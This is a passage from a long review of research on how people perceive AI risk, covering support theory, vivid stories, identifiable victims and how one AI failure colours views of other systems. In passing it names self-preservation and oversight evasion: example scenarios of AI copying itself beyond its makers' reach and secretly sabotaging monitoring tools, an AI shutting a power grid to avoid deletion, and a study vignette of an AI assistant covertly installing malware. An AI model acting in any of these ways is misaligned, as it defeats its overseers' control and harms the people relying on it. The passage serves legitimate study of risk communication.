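But the theory also gives a reason to expect little effect on the abstract risk. A reader who thinks concretely about Wan will notice the drug and the doses, and may miss the general point that a widely used system gave advice its makers did not intend. That point connects her death with more powerful systems. So the theory could explain either more worry about losing control of AI or no change, and an experiment can test it properly only if the researchers say in advance which they expect.

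### Support theory

An example can also remind people of a possibility they had overlooked. *Support theory*, which Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, explains how this could change an estimate. It holds that people judge the probability of an event as someone describes it to them, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has some amount of *support*, which is how strong the evidence for it seems to the person at that moment. The judged probability of A, when the only alternative is B, is:

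P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s(A) is the support for A and s(B) is the support for B. Many descriptions cover several possibilities, and people don't think of all of them. Listing the possibilities separately, which Tversky and Koehler called *unpacking*, usually increases their total support. If A consists of two possibilities that cannot both happen, A₁ and A₂, then:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

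Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking Stanford students about causes of death in the United States. One group put the chance that a randomly chosen death was from natural causes at 58 per cent on average. Another group judged the parts of that category separately and gave 22 per cent to heart disease, 18 per cent to cancer and 33 per cent to other natural causes. These add up to 73 per cent, although both groups were judging the same set of deaths.

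Now suppose that a person's support for "people will lose control of AI by 2050" is 2, and their support for "people will keep control" is 98. Their estimate of the chance of losing control is 2/(2 + 98), or 2 per cent. A researcher then describes the first possibility as four separate scenarios:

- An AI system copies itself to computers that its makers can't reach.
- A military system stops obeying orders.
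- AI agents secretly sabotage the tools that people use to monitor them.
- Governments hand over so many decisions to AI that they cannot take them back.

If each of the four scenarios has a support of 1, their total support is 4. The support for keeping control is still 98, so the estimate becomes 4/(4 + 98), or about 3.9 per cent. The estimate has almost doubled, although the person has learned no new fact about AI.

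Unpacking the other side has the opposite effect. If the researcher listed ways people might keep control, and this raised support for that side from 98 to 198, the original estimate would fall to 2/200, or 1 per cent. The theory does not determine which description gives the most accurate answer. A long list of disasters may correct an oversight or exaggerate the danger.

Wan's death is not an example of any of the four scenarios, so support theory predicts that it will have little effect unless it reminds the reader of one of them. A reader might be struck by how much she relied on the chatbot and then think about governments relying on AI. If that raised the support for losing control from 2 to 3, the estimate would rise to 3/101, or about 3 per cent.

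### The conjunction fallacy

Unpacking adds scenarios joined by "or", any of which would make the event happen. The parts of a detailed story are joined by "and", so each added part is something else that has to happen. People make the *conjunction fallacy* when they judge a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone. This is always a mistake, because the combination can't happen without each of its parts.

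In a 1983 paper, Tversky and Kahneman reported asking professional forecasters to estimate the chances of events in the following year. One group gave a typical estimate of 0.14 per cent for a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Another group gave a typical estimate of 0.47 per cent for a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break. The combination could not be more likely than the break alone, but the invasion made the story more convincing by giving a reason for the break.

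The same thing could happen with stories about AI. The event "an AI system learns that engineers plan to delete it, and shuts down a national power grid to stop them" cannot be more likely than "an AI system shuts down a national power grid", because it also requires the motive to be true. Some readers may still find it more believable because the system has a motive. Humanoid robots in a film about losing control of AI are also an added detail that would have to be true.

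A reader who had never considered that an AI system might act to avoid deletion could reasonably raise their estimate of a shutdown for any reason after reading the detailed version. The error is to think that the detailed story is more likely than the general event that includes it.

### How a risk spreads through society

Most people hear about AI failures secondhand, from journalists, politicians or friends, who choose what to pass on. The *social amplification of risk framework*, which Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed in 1988, describes how this affects public reactions. The people and organisations that relay news of a hazard interpret it, and may exaggerate it or play it down. As a result, the public can be greatly alarmed by a minor hazard or ignore a serious one. The public's reaction can then lead to lawsuits and new rules, which produce more news.

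The framework doesn't specify what happens in the reader's mind, so availability or dread can also play a part. It predicts that two similar accidents can have very different effects if one receives much more coverage. It also implies that the source of a warning matters. An incident that safety researchers describe as a warning about future AI may affect beliefs about losing control of AI more than one that journalists treat as a medical story.

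Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation*, tested one part of the framework on AI. Their 491 participants, most recruited through a Chinese research website, read about a chatbot that gives health information. About half read a text that emphasised convenience and practical value, and the rest read one that emphasised wrong answers, missed warning signs and the danger of relying on the system too much. The text also described the chatbot as either a medical specialist or a general assistant, and included a report from earlier users who had found it either better or worse than expected.

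Participants who read about the dangers saw more risk in using the chatbot. Liu and Zhang's figures imply a difference of about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, or roughly one standard deviation, which is a large effect for a short text. These participants were, however, no less favourable towards using the chatbot and no less willing to use it. The report from earlier users had about half as much effect on perceived risk, but it changed both attitudes and willingness to use the chatbot.

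No group read a neutral text, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the warnings raising perceived risk and how much from the praise lowering it. The risk questions covered harm, wrong decisions and uncertainty, all related to one chatbot, and the warnings were general and did not describe a particular victim. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the emphasis of a text can change how risky a chatbot seems, but it provides little evidence about whether a concrete example can change beliefs about losing control of AI. It also left out the spread of news from one person or organisation to another, which is central to the framework.

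Risk messages may also affect people's later experiences with AI. *The guarded engagement loop* (Syharat, Zaghi and Motaref, 2026) proposes, but does not test, the hypothesis that worried users tell a chatbot less about what they need and give up sooner. They would then get worse answers, which would seem to confirm that the system is unreliable.

### Telling the processes apart

If an experiment finds that Wan's story makes people more worried about losing control of AI, almost any of these processes could explain it. Researchers can narrow down the explanation by choosing comparisons in which the processes would produce different results.

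| Comparison | One prediction | A competing prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A sad story unrelated to AI, or no story | Dread: the sad story makes AI seem riskier | Signal value: it makes no difference to AI |
| A fatal AI failure with a known cause, or a harmless one that nobody can explain | Dread: the fatal failure has more effect | Signal value: the unexplained failure has more effect |
| Thinking of two ways to lose control of AI, or ten | Availability: thinking of ten lowers the estimate, because it is difficult | Support theory: thinking of ten raises it, because each way adds support |
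| The same AI failure nearby and recent, or far away and long ago | Construal level theory: the nearby failure makes harm from AI seem more likely | Support theory: both have the same effect if they bring the same scenarios to mind |

The third comparison can distinguish availability from support theory only if participants have to think of the ten ways themselves. If the researcher provides the list, reading it takes little effort, and both theories could predict a higher estimate.

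Measuring several judgments also helps. Support theory is about probability judgments, so it doesn't explain why an example would make people think that losing control of AI would be worse if it happened. Dread could affect how worried people are, how likely they think the event is and how strongly they support regulation. Asking about risks unrelated to AI would show whether people have become more worried in general.

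How long the effect lasts is another clue. A bad mood may pass within hours, while a belief that AI companies don't understand their own products could last for months. If the effect disappears by the next day, fear is a more likely explanation than signal value. A lasting effect is harder to interpret, because people may have seen more news about the case in the meantime. Researchers would need to ask participants what they had read since the experiment and whether they had talked about it with anyone.

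## Do vivid stories raise concern more than statistics?

Tabi Ward and her colleagues compared stories about one person harmed by AI with figures on how many people it harms, for four AI risks. The stories raised concern slightly more than the figures did. Studies of vivid messages and of charity appeals also point to small effects, and several large experiments have found none.

### One victim or many

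Ward led the experiment for her honours thesis. She and her colleagues recruited 1,794 members of the public in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia through Prolific. Each person read one short story about facial recognition bias, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or the use of AI to design chemical weapons. Every story had one version that followed an individual victim and another that used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. The researchers drafted the stories with ChatGPT and edited them for consistency, so that differences in length or tone would not affect the results.

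Participants reported their concern about AI risks before and after reading a story. Concern rose in both groups, but the rise is hard to interpret because no group went without a story. Comparing the two versions of the story is more informative, since both groups read something alarming and answered the same questions twice.

Concern was 0.06 points lower after the statistics than after the story of one victim (*b* = −0.06, standard error 0.03, *p* = 0.016). This is the gap we would see if six in every hundred readers chose an answer one point higher after the story. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large less than 2 per cent of the time. The true difference could be close to zero or nearly twice as large as the measured one.

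To find out why the versions differed, the researchers ran a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of an effect passes through another variable. They used participants' ratings of how vivid the story was and how controllable the risk seemed. Vividness accounted for about 0.04 of the 0.06 points and perceived control for almost none. The researchers could not distinguish the remaining 0.02 from zero, so they described the effect as "fully mediated by vividness".

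The data don't justify such a firm conclusion. The margin of error on the remaining 0.02 is wide enough to include a direct effect as large as the whole difference between the versions. The researchers also varied the victim rather than vividness itself, so readers may have rated a story as more vivid because it worried them.

The write-up is also inconsistent about which stories were more vivid. In the main text, the researchers report that participants found the stories about individuals more vivid, but in one figure caption they describe these stories as less vivid. The caption is probably wrong. If it were right, the stories about individuals could have raised concern through vividness only if vivid stories made people less concerned, which would contradict the researchers' advice to make risks vivid.

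It is less clear what the participants were concerned about. The researchers call their measure "concern about AI risks" in one place and "concern about risk" in another, so the measure could cover AI in general or only the danger in the story. If a deepfake story made people more concerned only about deepfakes, the experiment doesn't show how it affected their view of AI as a whole. Either way, the researchers measured concern, not how likely people thought a loss of control was.

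### Victims of disasters that have not happened

The most compelling story was about one victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. It was invented and set in the future, while the other stories came from news reports. Ward and her colleagues note that existential risks could affect billions of people but are hard to convey because they have not yet occurred, so there are no victims to interview. The nerve-agent story suggests that inventing one victim and describing what happens to them could help.

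A single story is weak evidence for this approach. Nerve agents are more frightening than biased cameras, so the story may have stood out because of its subject. A fairer test would present the same danger as a real event to some readers and as an imagined one to others. The story is also about a weapon that somebody has to make and release, so a reader could be terrified of it and still believe that people will always be able to switch AI systems off.

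One reader of the results, who mainly wanted to warn people about extinction, doubted that they would apply to extinction stories, which have to be specific but seem to backfire when they are too specific. The reader gave no data, but there is a plausible reason for the objection. A story in which an AI system takes over a particular laboratory in a particular year gives people more details to dispute, and those who reject that route to disaster may dismiss other routes too. Sherman and colleagues provide some indirect support, because students in their study thought a disease less likely after struggling to picture its symptoms.

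Another reader questioned whether communicators should aim for concern at all. The reader thought vivid writing was worthwhile if it was technically accurate and left people with a correct understanding of the problem, but that concern without such accuracy and understanding was a poor goal. Ward and her colleagues took no position on whether more concern would be good. They suggested that the television series *Chernobyl* may have gone too far in its portrayal of nuclear power.

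Their practical advice also went beyond their data. They contrasted two ways of explaining the danger of advanced AI: a thought experiment in which someone asks an AI system to copy a strawberry down to its cells, and a description of AI systems that earn money, rent more computers and grow to a "population" of billions. They expected the second to be more effective because it is easier to imagine, but they had tested neither, and neither has an individual victim.

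*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaigns centred on existential risk have not led to sustained public action. It suggests that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no link between extinction and their own lives. A story about an invented victim might help readers see that link, especially if the victim resembles them. But if the victim's death is frightening, the story could make readers more reluctant to think about death.

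### Does vividness make a message more persuasive?

Ward's explanation depends on an old idea in psychology. Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross argued that vivid information influences people more than dull, abstract information does. They described information as *vivid* if it is emotionally interesting, concrete enough to create mental images, and close to the audience in time, place or the senses. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence in 1982 and concluded that the effect was "weak if existent at all".

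*Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) combined the results of 43 experiments with 7,575 participants in total. On average, vivid messages moved attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations (SD) more than dull ones, and intentions to act by 0.39 SD more. Excluding studies with unusually extreme results shrank both effects by almost half, to 0.17 and 0.22. Blondé and Girandola still treat the conclusion as unchanged because both effects remained statistically significant.

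Journals may also have been more willing to publish small studies when the effects were large, which would inflate the average. There was some sign of this in the results, although the formal tests were not significant (*p* = 0.07 for attitudes and 0.09 for intentions). The researchers concluded that such bias was unlikely, but it remains a reasonable worry because the results were so close to the usual threshold of 0.05.

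The average also combines very different kinds of vividness, including photographs, sound effects and concrete wording. Only three of the experiments directly compared statistics with narratives or anecdotes. One, a Dutch study of a health topic with 118 participants, reported an effect of 2.22 SD on intentions, the largest in the collection. The other two measured attitudes and found differences of 0.12 and −0.08 SD, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. Results this far apart give a campaigner little basis for choosing between a story and a statistic.

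Vividness also had less effect on attitudes when the topic was negative, as in studies of health threats, than when it was positive, as in many advertisements. The difference was about 0.41 SD, which is larger than the average effect. Warnings about AI are negative, so the average may overstate the effect of making them vivid. Most of these experiments asked about products or healthy behaviour, and few measured anything like a belief about a future disaster.

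Vivid details can even make a message less persuasive. In a 1993 experiment by Kurt Frey and Alice Eagly, people who heard a concrete version of an editorial agreed with it less than people who heard an abstract version. The researchers thought the vivid details had distracted listeners from the argument. Someone absorbed in the symptoms of nerve-agent poisoning might similarly pay little attention to how AI made the weapon easier to design.

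In 1988, Rebecca Collins, Taylor and colleagues offered an explanation for why so many communicators rely on vividness if it has so little effect. In two experiments, people judged vivid messages to be more persuasive, but the messages did not change their own attitudes any more than dull ones did. Campaigners who ask test audiences which story is most compelling could therefore pick one that changes attitudes no more than a duller story would.

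A study that measures concern straight after a story could miss part of the story's effect if that effect depends on memory. Some researchers have found that vivid information had no immediate advantage but influenced judgments later, when people had to rely on what they remembered. In the meta-analysis, effects were larger in studies whose participants recalled more of the message, although only eight experiments on attitudes had the data to test this.

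### Identifiable victims

The *identifiable victim effect* is a stronger response to one named person's harm than to the same harm presented as a statistic. Most of the evidence comes from charity appeals. Lee and Feeley's meta-analysis, *The identifiable victim effect* (2016), covered 41 studies and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying the victim and the help people offered. For two groups of equal size, this corresponds to a difference of about 0.1 standard deviations.

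The effect was reliable mainly under conditions such as when an appeal showed a photograph of a single child who bore little responsibility for being poor, and when it asked for money. Few stories about AI risk resemble this. Bowen Wan was an adult who chose to consult a chatbot, and some readers may hold her partly responsible. A story about a child humiliated by a deepfake would fit the conditions better, but pitying the child would not necessarily make readers fear AI more.

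*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007), one of the best-known studies of the identifiable victim effect, compared donations to identifiable and statistical victims. *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier, Wong and Feldman, 2024) repeated the study and found no support for the effect. Identifying the victim explained 0.0 per cent of the variation in people's responses (95 per cent confidence interval 0 to 0.3 per cent).

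The replication and the meta-analysis are both consistent with a very small effect, though the replication is also consistent with none. The meta-analysis's correlation of 0.05 means that identifying the victim explains 0.25 per cent of the variation (0.05² = 0.0025), which is just inside the replication's interval.

An experiment would need about 1,570 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 SD. Ward had roughly 900 people for each version, though measuring concern beforehand makes a study more sensitive. Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments, which had more than 10,000 participants in total according to the University of Zurich, were better sized to detect effects this small.

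Other replications have also failed. In 2005, Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov reported that identifying a victim made people more willing to contribute only when there was a single victim. A later replication with 2,003 Americans found no difference in willingness to contribute between a single identified victim and a single unidentified one.

Identifying a victim may affect people's feelings more reliably than their actions. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* reports experiments in which identified victims produced the intended emotional reactions but did not reliably increase donations. Ward's result fits this pattern because concern is closer to a feeling than a donation is. Campaigners therefore have less reason to expect the same stories to lead people to write to a politician or support a new law.

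Describing fewer victims is a separate technique from naming a victim, although writers often combine the two. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 95 samples with 13,259 people, found that larger groups of victims tended to receive less help. By contrast, the studies in *The elusive power of the individual victim* found that appeals about one victim had no advantage over appeals about many in their effects on emotions, helping or support for policies.

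One of Ward's two versions described a single identified person, and the other described a large number of unidentified people. Her experiment therefore can't separate the effect of identifying a victim from the effect of having only one. A third version about an identified group, such as the pupils in one class, would help separate the two effects.

### Scenarios from real incidents

Vivid details might also help people recognise risks they would otherwise overlook, and Li and colleagues designed their scenario survey around this possibility. The 24 scenarios cover 12 kinds of failure, and eight experts checked which failures they illustrated. In one, the invented chatbot Waso gives a cook a recipe containing nuts for a friend with a nut allergy. In another, based on a real incident, it recommends putting down a dog with diarrhoea.

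Participants named a wide range of risks across these situations. They generally knew about failures that users can see in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but many were unaware of failures that arise earlier, when developers collect data or decide how to release a system. Scenarios about everyday use may therefore draw little attention to decisions made inside AI companies, which are central to many arguments about loss of control.

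Earlier surveys give a different impression of the public. Oppenlaender and colleagues found that people knew about the risks image generators pose to society, such as job losses, but not about risks to themselves, such as legal trouble over copyright. Tolsdorf and colleagues asked about chatbot risks from a standard academic list, and respondents thought most of them unlikely, except misinformation and unhelpful answers.

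The surveys differed in more than how concrete they were, so we can't conclude from them that concrete scenarios convince people of risks that abstract descriptions don't. They asked different people about different systems and risks, and they didn't all ask the same questions. People may also find a wrong recipe easier to believe in than a risk such as discrimination simply because chatbots often make mistakes. If so, a one-line description of the recipe would be just as convincing.

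Li and colleagues randomly assigned the scenario each participant saw, so the scenarios can be compared with each other. A direct test would also randomly assign some participants to read an abstract description of the same failure, such as "a chatbot may give unsafe advice about food", and ask everyone how likely that failure is.

Even a positive result would be about failures much smaller than the ones that worry existential risk researchers. None of the 24 scenarios requires a chatbot to have its own goals or to resist correction, so a participant could think all of them were likely and conclude that the main danger of AI is carelessness.

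### Stories about the reader's own life

A story about a stranger may have little effect because readers assume it could not happen to them. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to overcome this by having people write about themselves. Participants first answered questions about their lives. The system, built from several AI agents, then wrote the opening of a story in which a policy risk had come true for that person. The participant continued the story, and whenever they paused, the system suggested the next few words, which they could accept or ignore.

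The researchers tested the system in two randomised experiments, neither of which was about AI risk. The first, with 1,007 participants, was about US science funding. People wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut grants for training doctors and scientists. The second, with 894 participants, was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their everyday lives.

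In each experiment, one comparison group read a text by experts on the same topic, and the other used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. All participants then rated how close the issue felt to their own lives (the opposite of psychological distance in construal level theory) and answered questions about policy.

| Topic and comparison group | Increase in closeness (SD) | Increase in policy support (SD) |
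|---|---|---|
| Science funding: expert text | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Science funding: unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite security: expert text | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Satellite security: unrelated writing | 0.90 | 0.67 |

Writing a personal story made the problem feel closer by almost the same amount in both experiments, but it increased policy support much more in the satellite experiment. People can evidently feel that a problem is much closer without changing their minds about what the government should do.

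Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger change for satellite security because it divides Americans less than science funding does. Better measurement could also explain some of the difference between the topics. The researchers measured policy attitudes with only two questions in the first experiment. They switched to seven sliders in the second, partly to give people who already supported the policy room to move higher.

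The comparison with the expert text is also harder to interpret for science funding. Participants who used the system imagined their own medical care getting worse, while the expert text told the story of a girl whom a new treatment had cured of cancer. The stories therefore involved different events, one frightening and one hopeful, as well as different people. In the satellite experiment, both groups imagined an attack, so personalisation better explains that result.

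The researchers estimated that feeling closer to the issue explained much of the change in attitudes, but they had not randomised closeness. For science funding, they attributed a 0.33 SD rise in policy support to closeness, although support rose by only 0.10 SD overall compared with unrelated writing. Either something else about the exercise reduced support, or people who felt closer to the issue were more supportive for some other reason.

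Familiarity with the topic made a clearer difference. The personal story increased policy support by 0.32 SD compared with the expert text among people who knew little about science funding, but had almost no effect among those who knew more. If judgments of AI risk follow the same pattern, personal stories would mostly influence people who have thought little about the subject.

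## How far does one AI failure count against other AI systems?

Bowen Wan's family blames one company's chatbot for her death. Her story can change what people think of AI in general only if they count it against systems she never used. Experiments show that people generalise this way, and that they generalise more from a machine's mistake than from a person's. It is less clear what they conclude about danger, because a foolish mistake can make AI look either unsafe or incapable.

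### Algorithmic transference

Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy, received 56 hours of home care a week until the state began calculating hours with an algorithm, which gave her 32. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung showed 205 people a short article about her, based on a real news report. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half read the same article with "a person" in its place. The first group then rated how likely it was that another algorithm would make wrong calculations in the same job in Kentucky, and the second group rated how likely it was that another person would, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations.

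People generalize from one algorithm's failure to other algorithms more than they generalize from one person's failure to other people. The researchers call this *algorithmic transference*. They ran 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants in total, mostly about government benefits. The difference between algorithms and people was usually between 0.3 and 0.7 SD, and it reached 0.99 SD in a study about police departments that used AI to help prevent child abuse.

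| Topic and participants | Another algorithm will err | Another person will err |
|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits (205 people) | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Social security (300 people, representative of the US) | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| Benefit fraud (202 people with a technology background) | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Unemployment benefits, no note about variety | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| Unemployment benefits, with a note about variety | 4.64 | 4.45 |

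Every group in these studies read about a failure, so some of the difference could come from people who already thought algorithms were bad at calculating benefits. In several studies, the researchers tried to address this by telling all participants that 35 to 40 per cent of such calculations are wrong on average. The difference remained, but participants could still have believed that algorithms made more than their share of the errors.

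### Algorithm aversion

*Algorithm aversion* concerns people's trust in the same algorithm after it makes a mistake. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues reported that people had no clear preference between an algorithm and a human adviser when they didn't know how well either performed. After seeing both make mistakes, they lost more confidence in the algorithm. Later researchers found an exception for algorithms that can learn from their errors.

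A reader of Wan's story who stops asking ChatGPT about medicines shows something like algorithm aversion. If the reader also stops trusting a hospital's diagnostic software, that is closer to transference. Only transference moves the reader from judging one system towards judging AI in general.

### Do people think all algorithms are alike?

Longoni and colleagues attribute transference to how people sort others into groups. People tend to see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own. In a preliminary survey, 300 people rated how much they belonged to the same group as various human and algorithmic decision-makers. The ratings averaged 5.34 out of 7 for the humans and 1.86 for the algorithms.

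The researchers then asked 502 people how similar to one another the algorithms, or the people, doing this kind of work were likely to be. Algorithms scored 5.60 out of 7 for similarity and people scored 4.46. In a mediation analysis, perceived similarity accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap in expected errors. But people who expected the second algorithm to fail might have rated the algorithms as similar for that reason. The gap was about the same size whatever people scored on a 16-question quiz about AI and algorithms, so ignorance of AI did not seem to explain it.

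A further experiment with 403 people gives better evidence because it varied similarity directly. Some participants read a note saying that states use different contractors, so their algorithms "share very few similarities". The note lowered the rating of the second algorithm from 5.28 to 4.64, which was no longer significantly higher than the rating of a person. A general dislike of algorithms can't easily explain this, because the note gave people who just expected algorithms to do worse no reason to change their minds. But participants who read the note were almost told outright that one algorithm's failure was no guide to another's, and few news stories include anything similar.

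Human oversight also removed the difference. Participants who read about a failed algorithm rated another one at 5.39 if it would decide alone, but at 4.30 if it would assist a person who made the final decision. Longoni and colleagues suggest that people no longer see an algorithm and a human working together as an out-group. A simpler explanation is that a person can catch the algorithm's mistakes. Someone could believe that the two algorithms were identical and still expect fewer wrong decisions with a human in charge.

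Whom people blame for a failure may also affect how much they distrust other AI systems afterward. In a study of 299 people, Longoni and colleagues described the same benefits scandal as the fault of an algorithm, a person or a brand. Participants thought another algorithm was more likely to fail (5.14) than another person (4.46) or another brand (4.21). When the story named a brand, they mostly assumed people had made the decisions. News coverage that presents Wan's death as a company's negligence might therefore damage trust in other AI systems less than coverage that presents it as something a chatbot did.

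In all of these studies, the second algorithm did the same kind of work as the first. The failure of a benefits calculator in Arkansas affected opinions of another benefits calculator in Kentucky, and the researchers did not ask about chatbots, weapons or future AI. Studies of real events could test whether a crash can affect opinions of AI systems that don't drive cars.

### When the AI means to do harm

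Many people who fear losing control of AI are thinking of systems that harm people on purpose, rather than systems that make calculation errors. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) tested whether one AI's deliberate wrongdoing affects judgments of others. Participants read about an office assistant that secretly installed malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind with its work. The damage disrupted its colleagues, and managers scolded many of them for poor performance. Other participants read that the assistant had installed ordinary software by the usual procedure. Some people read that the assistant was an AI and others that it was human.

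Everyone then rated how likely the assistant and others of its kind were to act immorally, for example to "do something illegal even if an authority figure told them not to". In the first experiment, with 720 people, the sabotage raised the rating of chatbot assistants in general from 2.74 to 3.93 out of 7. It raised the rating of human assistants from 2.67 to 3.49, and the difference between the two increases was not significant.

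In their second experiment, with 684 people, Manoli and colleagues called the assistant Ezal and asked about AIs and humans "in general". The sabotage raised the rating of how likely AIs were to act immorally from 2.51 to 3.61, or by roughly 0.8 SD, while the rating for humans hardly moved, from 4.05 to 4.15. The researchers call this a double standard. Yet even after reading about the malicious AI, people thought AIs less likely to act immorally than humans, having started with a much more favourable view of AIs.

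Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see humanity as varied and AIs as all much the same, which fits Longoni's explanation. But in the second experiment, the researchers named the assistant, widened the groups, and asked each participant about both humans and AIs. Any of these changes could have prevented the spread to humans. They also excluded many people who had misread the story, including some who were wrong about whether the assistant was an AI. This left 149 to 183 people in each group of the second experiment, so the groups may no longer have been quite alike.

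Even so, these experiments come closer to misalignment than the benefits studies do, because the assistant pursued a goal its employer did not intend. They also had a comparison group that read about no wrongdoing. Participants judged how inclined AIs are to misbehave, but not whether AIs could get away with it.

### Easy tasks and hard tasks

ChatGPT passed a business school exam before it could reliably count the letter "r" in "strawberry", a combination that would be very strange in a person. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people judge AI as they would judge a person, and so take its failures on easy tasks as a sign of low ability. They call this *human projection* and model it mathematically.

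The model starts with how people judge each other. Each person has some level of ability, θ, and each task some level of difficulty, δ. The chance of success, p(θ, δ), increases with ability and decreases with difficulty. Two further assumptions concern what a single result reveals:

- Success on a hard task is stronger evidence of high ability than success on an easy one, because weak performers rarely manage it.
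- Failure on an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than failure on a hard one, because strong performers rarely fail it.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose you think an AI system is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong system passes an easy task 99 per cent of the time and a hard one 60 per cent of the time, while a weak system passes them 90 per cent and 10 per cent of the time. If the system fails the easy task, Bayes' rule gives:

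P(strong | fails easy task) = (0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.10) ≈ 9%

The same calculation for the other results gives:

| Result | Chance that the system is strong |
|---|---|
| Before any result | 50% |
| Fails the easy task | 9% |
| Fails the hard task | 31% |
| Passes the easy task | 52% |
| Passes the hard task | 86% |

This reasoning depends on knowing which tasks are easy for the system. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people fill this gap with what is easy for humans. In their model, the difficulty that people think a task has for AI is:

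perceived difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for AI

The number λ measures, from 0 to 1, how strongly people project human difficulty onto AI. At 0 they judge correctly how hard a task is for AI, and at 1 they assume it is as hard for AI as it is for humans. If counting letters is hard for a language model, someone with a λ of 1 will treat a miscount as a failure on an easy task and lower their opinion of the model too much.

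### The mathematics experiment

Dreyfuss and Raux gave the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT answered 82 per cent of the problems correctly, compared with 67 per cent for the average person. Its failure rate was about a fifth whether humans found the problems easy or hard. That version is long out of date, but the experiment was about people's expectations.

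The researchers asked 911 people to estimate the chance that ChatGPT had solved particular problems, and another 222 to do the same for a randomly chosen person. For every 10-point increase in the share of humans who got a problem wrong, the estimates for ChatGPT fell by about 3 points and those for a person by about 7. People gave ChatGPT about a 90 per cent chance on the easiest problems and 65 per cent on the hardest. They overestimated ChatGPT on the easy problems and underestimated it on the hard ones.

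Participants next estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved one very hard problem, saw how it had done on a different one, and revised their estimate. In the researchers' regression, seeing it solve a hard problem raised the estimate about 13 percentage points more than seeing it solve an easy one. Seeing it fail an easy problem lowered the estimate only about 5 points more than seeing it fail a hard one. So in this experiment, a problem's difficulty affected participants' estimates more when ChatGPT solved it than when it failed.

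Making AI seem human may strengthen projection. In another experiment, participants chose whether a person or an AI should solve easy problems and hard ones. People got 78 per cent of the easy problems and 23 per cent of the hard ones right, while the AI got 66 per cent of both right, so the best choice was to give the easy problems to a person and the hard ones to the AI. When the AI appeared as a friendly assistant called Morgan, 34 per cent of participants gave it both kinds, compared with 15 per cent when it appeared as a "black box". These groups had only 59 and 58 people. In an earlier, larger sample, participants were also less likely to give both kinds to the black box than to Morgan, but they were no more likely to make the best choice.

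### The parenting chatbot

People don't usually encounter AI through mathematics problems, so Dreyfuss and Raux also ran an experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to an answer from a library that people have checked. When it makes a mistake, it usually gives a good answer to a different question.

The researchers looked for pairs of mistakes that were equally useless but not equally understandable. Someone who asks which car seat to buy might receive advice on where in the car to install one, or on the best brand of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily have misheard the question and given the installation advice. The researchers measured how understandable each mistake was by asking parents how likely a reasonable human was to misunderstand the question in the same way.

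They then showed 905 current or expectant parents three useful answers followed by two useless ones. About half of the parents saw useless answers that were understandable mistakes, and the rest saw strange ones. Estimates of how often Dewey answered correctly fell in both groups, but the drop was 80 per cent larger after the strange mistakes, and the drop in trust was 75 per cent larger.

Participants also chose between a link to the chatbot and a link to parenting articles. After the strange mistakes, 39 per cent chose the chatbot, compared with 49 per cent after the understandable ones. In the following three weeks, 1.3 per cent of the first group and 3.3 per cent of the second used the chatbot. That is about 6 people compared with 15, so the difference in use is much less certain than the difference in choices. The experiment shows that strange mistakes damage an AI system's reputation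 more than understandable ones, but it doesn't show that they damage the reputation of other systems, because all of these measures concerned Dewey.

### From one ability to another

When a chatbot's bad medical advice shapes people's beliefs about dangerous AI, they are also generalising from one kind of task to another. People seem readier to do this for AI than for humans. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people answered trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set of 12 questions, they estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI system.

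Participants who got no feedback expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 points on average and another person by only 0.8. The other participants saw the real scores after every set. Although the researchers had chosen AI systems whose scores in each subject were close to those of the human partners, participants continued to treat the AI's abilities in the four subjects as more closely linked than a person's. When a weak AI did worse overall than they had expected, they lowered their estimates in all four subjects, including mathematics and video games, where they had started out underestimating it.

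People noticed some of the AI's strengths and weaknesses, so they did not treat it as having a single level of ability. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) found clearer limits to how far people generalise. The researchers asked people to estimate the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and let them revise the estimate. When the questions were paired at random, most people did not change their estimate. The researchers then had to search for pairs that would change people's minds, and collected 18,972 responses covering 79 kinds of task.

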